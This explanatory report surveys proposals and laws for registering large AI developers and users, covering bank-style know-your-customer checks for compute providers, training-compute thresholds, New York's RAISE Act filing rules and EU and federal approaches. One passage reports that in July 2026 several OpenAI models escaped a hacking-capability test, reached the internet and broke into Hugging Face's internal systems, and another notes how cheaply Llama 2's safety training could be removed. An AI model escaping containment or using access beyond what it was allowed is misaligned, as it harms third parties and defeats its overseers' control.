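# Registering the developers and users of large AI models

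## What it means to register AI developers and their users

Registering AI developers and users means recording, with a government or with a company that answers to one, who builds the most powerful AI models, who supplies the computing power for them and who uses them. Many of the proposals date from 2023, and some have since become law. Supporters argue that too little is publicly known about these models. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) called for a government register, arguing that officials knew only what the companies chose to disclose and that even the companies could only guess what their rivals were building.

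### How a large model is made and used

A large AI model begins with a training run, a long computation in which software adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The run takes far more computing power than an ordinary company owns. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that house tens of thousands of AI accelerators, chips designed for this kind of arithmetic. At one early site west of Des Moines, Iowa, Microsoft built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 graphics processors for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed GPT-4 on the infrastructure there. Because such sites cost so much to build, many developers instead rent chips from a compute provider, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and use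 them over a network.

When the training run ends, the developer has a file of weights and can make the model available in two ways. It can keep the file and answer requests through a platform, such as the ChatGPT app or an API, a programming interface through which other companies build the model into their own products. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and alter it without the developer's involvement. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such open-weight models for download, already held more than 120,000 models in late 2023, according to Guha, Lawrence and colleagues in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*.

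### What the developer, the compute provider and the platform can see

The developer knows the most about a model's size, training data, methods and the results of any safety tests, and knows it first, while the model is still being trained. Requiring the developer to report gives the authority this information directly, but the authority then has to trust what the developer reports. Guha and colleagues point out that officials could check some claims only through in-depth audits, which they may lack the power or staff to do. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it also cannot see who runs them.

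The compute provider knows who pays the bill and how many chips the customer rents for how many hours, so it can work out the total number of operations. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably also tell whether a customer was training a very large model or running a finished one, using basic technical data they already hold. Without access to the customer's code and training data, however, the provider cannot confirm what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a safety test that it promised. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, techniques of this kind might let a customer prove facts about a training run while keeping the data secret.

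The platform's operator can see accounts, requests and answers. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, lists measures the operator can take, including asking for an identity document, asking what the customer wants the model for and watching for suspicious patterns. Identity matters because the same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it. A genuine security firm may use a model to find weaknesses in a bank's software so that it can repair them, but an unknown entity in North Korea should not get the same help. The operator does not see what a customer does with an answer afterwards, and someone who runs a downloaded model on private hardware does not need an account.

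### Registration, notification and licence

Registration means giving an authority one's identity and certain other facts. The authority does not approve the activity by registering it. Companies register when they incorporate. Suppliers can then check the register to see that a firm is not a sham, but the registrar does not judge whether the business is a good idea. Notification means telling an authority about a single event. In the United States, the maker of an insulin pump must tell the Food and Drug Administration if a malfunction kills or seriously injures a patient. A licence is permission that an authority can refuse or withdraw. Some American states, for example, issue a gun licence only to an applicant who completes a safety course, has no felony conviction, pays a fee and attends an interview with an official.

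In AI, a developer would register by filing its name, address and a description of its models. It would give notice by reporting that a training run had passed a certain size. Under a licensing system, it would have to wait for an official answer before starting the run or releasing the model.

Guha and colleagues distinguish registration from licensing by how much the authority does beforehand. Registration is close to a formality, whereas a licence requires review against a standard that someone must first write. They also warn that the names are unreliable. Pesticide approval in the United States is called "registration", but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it, so the process works as a licence. Even a plain filing duty can carry heavy penalties. Agents of foreign principals in the United States must register with the Department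 of Justice within ten days of agreeing to act, may not do the covered work until they have registered, and face up to five years in prison for a wilful violation.

Registration can be useful even when it doesn't require official approval. A register gives each developer and model a fixed entry, so officials who receive two incident reports can tell whether both concern the same system. Guha and colleagues also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after registration became compulsory for them. The precedent from clinical trials is less encouraging. Sponsors must record trial results in a federal database, but almost 55 per cent of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone although the law allowed fines of thousands of dollars a day. A filing duty is easy to enact, but it is harder to check the filings and pursue the people who never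 file.

### The banking model

Many proposals to identify AI customers borrow from the know-your-customer (KYC) duty in banking, which is part of the law against money laundering and terrorist financing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a version for companies that rent out chips, and lists the duties that American law places on financial institutions.

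Suppose a furniture importer wants to open an account. The bank first checks that the company exists and that the people who sign for it are who they claim to be. Then it looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury unit that enforces these duties, has defined a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 per cent of it. Without this second step, a shell company, which has a name and papers but no real business, could pass the identity check and hide the person behind it.

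Next the bank judges the risk. An importer with a long trading history may get routine treatment, while one whose money comes from an unclear source gets "enhanced due diligence", which means more questions and more proof. Once the account is open, the bank monitors whether the payments match the business the customer described. If a firm that declared a few shipments a year starts moving large sums every day, the bank reports its suspicion to the government, which can investigate. Because the bank does most of the checking, officials do not have to examine every customer.

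American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in one day. Some customers tried to avoid these reports by splitting a large sum across several days or accounts so that each part stayed under the limit. Congress made this practice, called "structuring", a crime. A developer could try something similar by splitting a large training project among several compute providers, none of which would see the whole project.

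*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours strict controls, presents KYC for AI computing as a natural extension of its success in finance. Egan and Heim recount a more mixed history. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, and customers became more evasive at the same time. Complying with financial-crime rules is also expensive, and cost an estimated $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much lighter burden in AI, because a high threshold would cover only a handful of very large customers.

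A deeper difference than cost is that KYC depends on one party checking another. A bank and its customer are normally separate, but several leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a company that does. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to in-house computing as well, so that a firm could not avoid them by not naming itself as a customer. This formally closes the loophole, but the firm would still be reporting on itself, and doubts about self-reporting were a large part of the case for an outside check.

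A bank also learns more from a payment than a compute provider learns from a rental. The bank sees the amount, sender and recipient, while the provider sees the chip-hours used and the customer's stated purpose. Egan and Heim concede that the provider may struggle to verify that purpose, since training a model and running one for many users both take intensive computation. The following year, Heim and colleagues were more optimistic about telling those two activities apart at large scale, but not about determining finer details. A compute threshold is also less stable than a threshold of ten thousand dollars, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

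The comparison with banks fails for a different reason on AI platforms, because their records are much more intimate. A bank records names and sums, but some people talk to an AI system as they would to a therapist or a close friend, and BlueDot warns that attaching a verified identity to such conversations could cause harm. The scheme also doesn't cover people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, much as a bank's records don't cover cash that nobody deposits.

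Finally, banking rules are coordinated internationally. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes common standards and publishes lists of countries that fail to apply them. Heim and colleagues think oversight of compute providers would also need many countries to take part, since developers could otherwise move their work to wherever the rules were loosest.

### From the 2023 debate to the July 2026 break-in

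Early in the debate, it was unclear whose names a government should ask for. In Semafor's *Governments want to know the identity of AI developers*, from April 2023, the policy researcher Matthew Mittelsteadt warned that publishing a list of the engineers behind a chatbot would invite harassment and help China and other adversaries target them. This objection is much weaker against a confidential filing by a company, the form Hadfield and colleagues chose.

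In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to license the most capable models. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and cloud supplier, endorsed the idea in its blueprint of 25 May and added a scheme called KY3C, short for "know your cloud, know your customer, know your content". Under the first part, the developer of a powerful model would have to know the cloud it used to train and run the model, and would use only licensed data centres. Under the second, the company that dealt directly with a customer would have to know who that customer was, at least for sensitive uses. The third was a duty to label AI-generated video, audio and similar material so that the public would know its origin.

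Microsoft's blueprint combined duties that other authors prefer to keep separate. Microsoft wanted licences for both the models and the data centres, and expected developers to notify the authority before large training runs. It also suggested that data-centre operators might report any use of computing power that looked like such a run. It left open who should collect and keep the customer data. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sold the kind of service that would need a licence. Guha and colleagues caution that AI regulation of this sort could favour powerful incumbents. Microsoft answered that developers would have several licensed vendors to choose from, and could build their own cloud if they met the technical standards.

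"Know-your-developer" follows the same pattern and is a label, not a legal term, for rules that let an authority know who trains powerful models. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) describes a related idea, which is to regulate the company instead of the model. A firm would then come under the rules because of, for example, its yearly spending on AI research.

Interest returned in 2026 after AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test of their hacking abilities, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters account in The Indian Express, *‘Unprecedented event’: Hugging Face CEO demands answers from OpenAI*, and security experts suspected human error in the way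 OpenAI had isolated the test. By September two members of the House of Representatives had a bill on security standards for agents, as Sabin reported in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026). An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, called for compulsory incident reports and independent review. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argued that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. OpenAI was already one of the best-known developers in the world, so listing its name and address in a register would hardly have stopped the attack. The incident is better evidence for prompt notification, and for records that connect an agent to whoever runs it, than for a register of names. Lopez (2026) addresses the connection between agents and their owners in *The OpenAI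 hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, arguing that the law can hold a company responsible for its agents but that this remedy does not reach an agent with no owner.

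## Which developers would have to register

A law that requires AI developers to register has to define which developers it covers. Lawmakers have used the amount of computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue and the model's capabilities, usually in combination.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses both computation and revenue to determine which developers must register. From 1 January 2027 it will apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run intended to use that much computation. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is also a "large frontier developer" and has to register with the state. A frontier developer with less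 revenue does not have to register. According to a November 2026 National Law Review guide, it still has to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has the same two thresholds but no register. New York's lawmakers took their definition of a frontier model from it almost word for word, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Cooley.

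Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, says the criteria include the size or quality of the data set, the number of registered users and the number of parameters. The presumption does not depend on the developer's revenue, so even a start-up with little revenue comes under the European rules if it trains a large enough model.

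### How to calculate training compute

A developer can estimate its training compute before a run starts, from two numbers that it has to choose anyway. One is N, the number of parameters in the model. The other is D, the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. The total number of operations, C, is then roughly:

C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations done per parameter for each token. The computer uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the model after comparing the prediction with the real text. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those in use.

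Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the EU's threshold and far below the American one. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26, which is over both. The same formula can estimate how much data a model was trained on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI models, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

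The formula describes pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from its whole data set. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards the attempts that succeed. New York adds the operations from both to the total. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, counting the later stages made little difference because pretraining took about 99 per cent of the computation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent, and many expected the share to grow.

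Suppose pretraining took 8.5 × 10^25 operations. If the later stages make up 1 per cent of the total, the model finishes at about 8.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold for a frontier model under New York's law. If they make up 20 per cent, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26, which is above it. A developer could pass the threshold months after pretraining ended, so Cooley advises companies to keep counting operations through the later stages.

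The formula leaves unclear which computation to count. Many developers train models partly on text that other models wrote, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation that produced this text belongs in the total. They ask the same about runs that crash and restart from a saved copy, and about experimental training that brings no improvement. If models learn continuously while people use them, training has no clear end, and counting all of that use would soon put almost any popular model over the threshold. Two states with the same threshold could regulate different models if they answered these questions differently. The RAISE Act lets New York's new office write rules to carry out the law, so the office can settle some of these questions.

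### How many models are over each line

Epoch AI searched model releases, benchmark rankings and popular downloads for models above the EU's threshold, and by mid-2025 had identified 33 publicly disclosed ones. Only two had an estimate above 10^26. The table lists six of the 33.

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Over 10^25 (EU) | Over 10^26 (New York, California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
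| Mistral Large | Mistral | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The list stops in mid-2025, so it leaves out about eighteen months of new models. A register of companies would be much shorter than a list of models, since the 33 models came from about a dozen developers. One model from Anthropic and one from xAI had the two highest estimates.

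Many of the estimates are rough, because developers often don't publish the size of a model or its data set. Epoch AI gave no figure for eight of the 33 models, and listed another 22 that might be over the EU's threshold. Where it lacked technical details, it often inferred the computation from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. An authority that relied on public information would make similar mistakes, so for models near the threshold it would depend on the developer's own count.

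The number of models above the compute thresholds should rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extended past trends in investment and chip performance and projected about 30 notable models over 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. The projection counts each pretraining run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model because the company built R1 from V3. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

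A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. In Epoch AI's central scenario, 235 models would be over 10^26 operations by 2030, but only 11 of that year's models would have used even a tenth as much computation as the largest. The EU already has this problem, because its threshold is about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The French company Mistral is an obvious example, since Mistral Large exceeds the current threshold by only about a tenth.

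The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not promised a change, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In July the EU postponed several other parts of the AI Act but left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

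### Whether computation is a good measure of risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers who defend compute thresholds, value them because a high threshold leaves out small actors and because a developer can measure the computation before it releases a model. An authority can then learn about a powerful model early enough to ask questions about it. Few supporters of the thresholds think that a model becomes dangerous at a particular number of operations.

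It is hard to find another property of a model that would make a better trigger. Dangerous capability is the obvious alternative, but researchers disagree about how to test for it, and developers often can't tell what a model can do until training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger would give developers a reason not to test. A company would come under the law if it tested its model and found skill in designing biological weapons, but not if it skipped the test. The EU's presumption avoids part of this problem, since a developer above the threshold can't escape the law by not testing its model.

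Ball and Ramakrishnan nevertheless think that training compute is a poor proxy and is getting worse. They cite several earlier critics, including the computer scientist Sara Hooker, author of *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The most common complaint is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers more and more ordinary developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI estimates that the run took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At that price per operation, 10^26 operations would have cost about $100 million.

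New York's original law counted a model as a frontier model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million. Legislators removed the cost condition in 2026. As prices fall, the 10^26 threshold will cover companies that the original test would have excluded. The revenue test will exempt the smaller ones from registering, but they will still have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

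Other critics worry about capable models that a threshold would miss. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Epoch AI thinks that these small models probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, which would put them below even the EU's threshold.

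Models like o1 also do better when they have more time to work on a question. The training total doesn't include this extra computation, because it happens while someone is using the model. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, claimed in a lecture in October 2024 that the extra time was equivalent to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. That figure may be generous, since he was describing his own company's product, but a far smaller gain would still let a model below the threshold match one above it. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together on one problem, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume such a group is safer than a single large model.

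Distillation has a similar effect. A developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and the small model picks up some of the larger one's abilities with much less computation of its own. New York's original law treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The amended law dropped this rule, as Cooley notes, so a distilled model now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

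Large training runs can also produce disappointing models. *Transformer*'s "Where have the really big AI models gone?" reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

These examples weaken the case for licensing more than the case for a register, because a licensing system could hold up a harmless model for months. Missing a dangerous model is serious under either system, which is a reason to set the registration threshold fairly low, or to let a regulator designate models that fall below it, as the Commission can.

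### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the requirement to register on characteristics of the company. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and say lawmakers could use spending on computation alone or combine spending with a compute threshold.

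Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. American law generally regulates a medicine as a product, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. A safe financial product, by contrast, can become risky overnight if something fails inside the bank. Similarly, an AI company with a safe model might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends on the rest of the trading system as well as on the model. Rules about a model's properties would not address any of these dangers.

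Under a rule for companies, regulators would also no longer have to decide when one model becomes another. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, ran into this difficulty when it checked whether companies had published the training data summaries that EU law requires. The group's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* discusses two OpenAI models called Luna and Sol. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna, it might owe only one summary, unless the two differ enough to count as separate models. If the rule applied to companies, OpenAI could report at regular intervals on everything it was training or running.

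A test based on a company's total spending would also count training runs that are too small to meet a compute threshold for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with computing power equal to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, and that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Each of those runs would use well under 10^26 operations, so none would meet New York's compute threshold.

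The obvious way to avoid a spending test is to split the work among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and can treat firms under common control as one. An attempt would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier. New York's revenue test similarly includes the revenue of every affiliate, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A small laboratory owned by a technology giant therefore counts as large. A minority investor's revenue would count only if the investor had control.

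A revenue test can exempt a developer that a spending test would cover. Suppose a start-up with no revenue raises $5 billion from investors and spends $2 billion training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It would be a frontier developer under New York's law, but it would not have to register or publish a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. New York's test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales jumped from $100 million to $5 billion in a single year would not have to register until the next one.

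A spending test could also miss a leading developer. Anthropic spent $433 million on computation and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings. Some of the more recent spending pays for answering customers' requests and would not count as research. Anthropic was already one of the leading developers in 2023, but its spending that year could well have been below $1 billion even with salaries and other research costs included.

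Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously another gap in the test, which is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the leaders, whose budgets are too small for the test to cover. There is some evidence that the lag is short. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, only six or seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They write that strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would invest heavily in protecting infrastructure such as power grids, and keep the company test for the leading firms.

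They also accept a compromise, in which a law uses a model's training compute to decide which companies it covers and then regulates each company as a whole. New York's law is close to this. It covers developers that have trained a single model with more than 10^26 operations, and it requires large developers to describe their internal governance, their cybersecurity and how they handle risks from models that they use only in-house.

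### Developers who modify someone else's model

Many companies modify a large model that another developer built instead of pretraining their own. For example, a hospital supplier might fine-tune an open-weight model on medical records. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls these companies downstream developers and the original developer the upstream one. A downstream developer can make a model more dangerous by improving its abilities or weakening its safeguards, and may do either unintentionally. If the upstream developer trained the model to refuse questions about obtaining chemical weapons, further training could make it answer them.

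Compute thresholds are badly suited to this problem because a modification can be dangerous without using much compute. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study of how cheaply someone could remove the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Removing it would have taken far fewer than 10^25 operations.

New York's definitions seem to exclude most companies that modify existing models. The New York State Senate's text includes the original training run in a model's total computation, so a lightly modified frontier model still exceeds 10^26 operations. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computation, and a company that only fine-tuned the model has used a small fraction of it. On this reading, the company is not a frontier developer even though its model is a frontier model. No court has tested this reading because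 the law is not yet in force, and the law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

The EU's position was also unsettled when Williams and colleagues wrote in March 2025. According to a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the AI Act, developers can modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, and they could then take on the duties of a model's provider. The Act did not make clear how much modification this would take. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these rules, had indicated that it expected very few downstream developers to qualify as providers.

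Williams and colleagues doubt that a broad rule for modifiers would work. There are many modifiers, from individuals to large corporations, and a small firm may not know enough about the underlying model to test it properly. The original developer knows the model but can't foresee every change. Williams and colleagues recommend first requiring the original developer to build in safeguards and restrict some kinds of modification. This could make developers too restrictive, and it gives a regulator no direct power over a modifier who gets past the safeguards. For that case, they recommend that governments prepare narrower duties, such as testing for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents, and apply them only to modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

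## Registering the company: New York's filing and proposals for federal licences

New York requires large frontier developers to file disclosure statements about themselves. The requirement is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, no such company may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of oversight. This applies wherever the company has its headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, must register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

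Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment added the registration requirement and created an office to handle the filings, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

### What a developer has to file

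The statement identifies the company and lists every name it does business under, its principal address and the address of each New York office. It also gives the names and details of three contacts. The first is responsible for receiving questions from the state and other government bodies, and the other two are substitutes.

A privately held developer must also list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. Suppose four funds own 30, 12, 5 and 4 per cent of a developer, and its founders and staff hold the rest in very small stakes. The developer must list the first three funds but not the fourth. If the second fund sells its shares, the developer must still list it as a former owner for five years. A bank applying the US Treasury's 25 per cent test would record only the first fund, unless one of the others controlled the company in some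 other way.

For a publicly traded company, the threshold for listing an owner is 50 per cent. Few shareholders of large listed companies own that much, so the list will often be empty. A private developer that went public could go from naming a dozen investors to naming none. This may soon matter, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Federal securities law already requires anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's shares to disclose it, which may be why New York requires less of listed companies.

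The filing requirement is less clear for a privately held subsidiary of a listed company. The 5 per cent rule applies if either the developer or its ultimate parent is private, and the 50 per cent rule applies if either is public, so both rules cover such a subsidiary. The difference does not matter if the parent owns the whole subsidiary, because both lists would contain only the parent. If an outside investor owns 20 per cent of the subsidiary, that investor would be listed only under the 5 per cent rule.

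The developer has to renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of a frontier model changes or the reported information changes materially. A company that registers in December 2026 would normally renew in December 2028, but if a new investor bought 8 per cent of the company in March 2027, it would probably have to renew then.

Large developers also pay the full cost of administering the law, which the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers, divides among them in "pro rata shares". Section 1428 does not specify the basis for these shares. If oversight cost $12 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $2 million each, while under shares based on revenue the biggest firms would pay most of the bill. A $2 million share would be less than 0.4 per cent of any large developer's revenue, since each takes in more than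 $500 million a year.

The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so customers, journalists and rivals can check whether a developer is on it. A company missing from the list has not necessarily broken the law, because it may earn too little to count as large or have no frontier model in New York. The law keeps the three contacts' details off the published list, which addresses most of the worry in the 2023 debate that a public register would expose individual engineers to harassment. The law neither requires nor forbids publishing the owners' names.

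### The portal and the office that runs it

Developers file through an online portal that opened on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, runs the portal. A company creates an account, confirms that the person using it can act for the developer, and submits the statement. The department has told large developers to finish by 1 January 2027. Developers will also report safety incidents to DIGIT.

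DIGIT is new and small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September. Gilman is the deputy director responsible for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that department staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff would join within months. This is probably enough people to keep a list of a dozen companies, but checking what those companies report would take many more.

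Accounts of the launch named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that would have to register, but did not report that either had done so. According to The Paypers, a news site about the payments industry, the state may act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

### What the statement leaves out

New York has built a register of companies, whereas Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly had asked for a register of large models. The items listed in section 1428 do not include the developer's models, training runs, compute provider or customers. A company could train five new frontier models in two years without having to change its statement.

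A developer must renew its statement when ownership of a frontier model is transferred, but the statement does not list the developer's models. DIGIT therefore could not tell from the register that a model had changed owners, and would have to rely on the company or on news of the transfer.

DIGIT may be able to close some of these gaps without a new law. Besides the listed items, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could add a question about models or training runs to its form. A developer might object that section 1428 was meant to identify companies, and a court would have to decide what the phrase allows the office to require.

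The state already gets some information about models under other parts of the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also send DIGIT a summary every three months of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. DIGIT should therefore learn about a model when the company releases it, and perhaps earlier if the company is already using it internally. Neither requirement makes developers report the start of a training run.

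Hochul opened a state research centre at Binghamton University on the same day as the portal, with more than 80 scientists, to test advanced AI systems independently. The centre has a similar problem because, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, it can only study what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models.

The filing requirement covers almost none of the customers who use AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer. A cloud company that runs another firm's model therefore does not have to file, and neither does an insurer that builds a claims assistant on one.

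Section 1428 bars unregistered developers from operating, but it is closer to a registration duty than to a licence, because it gives DIGIT no power to reject a complete and truthful statement on the ground that a model is unsafe. A developer with poor safeguards can therefore still register. Hochul has said she may want more control. One idea is to require a "kill switch", which Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes as an emergency mechanism for isolating or shutting down an advanced model that is out of control.

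### Federal proposals with the power to stop a model

Congress has debated licences for longer than registers. In May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. The subcommittee was led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. That September the two senators published a short framework along similar lines. Companies that made sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To obtain a licence, they would also have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. New York requires companies to register but not to obtain a licence.

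The framework was an outline, and Congress did not turn it into law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, included only one enacted statute as of 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

The proposals of 2026 differ mainly in how much power they would give officials over a model. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House of Representatives bill that relied on disclosure. It would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026). That ban could well have suspended New York's register within its first year.

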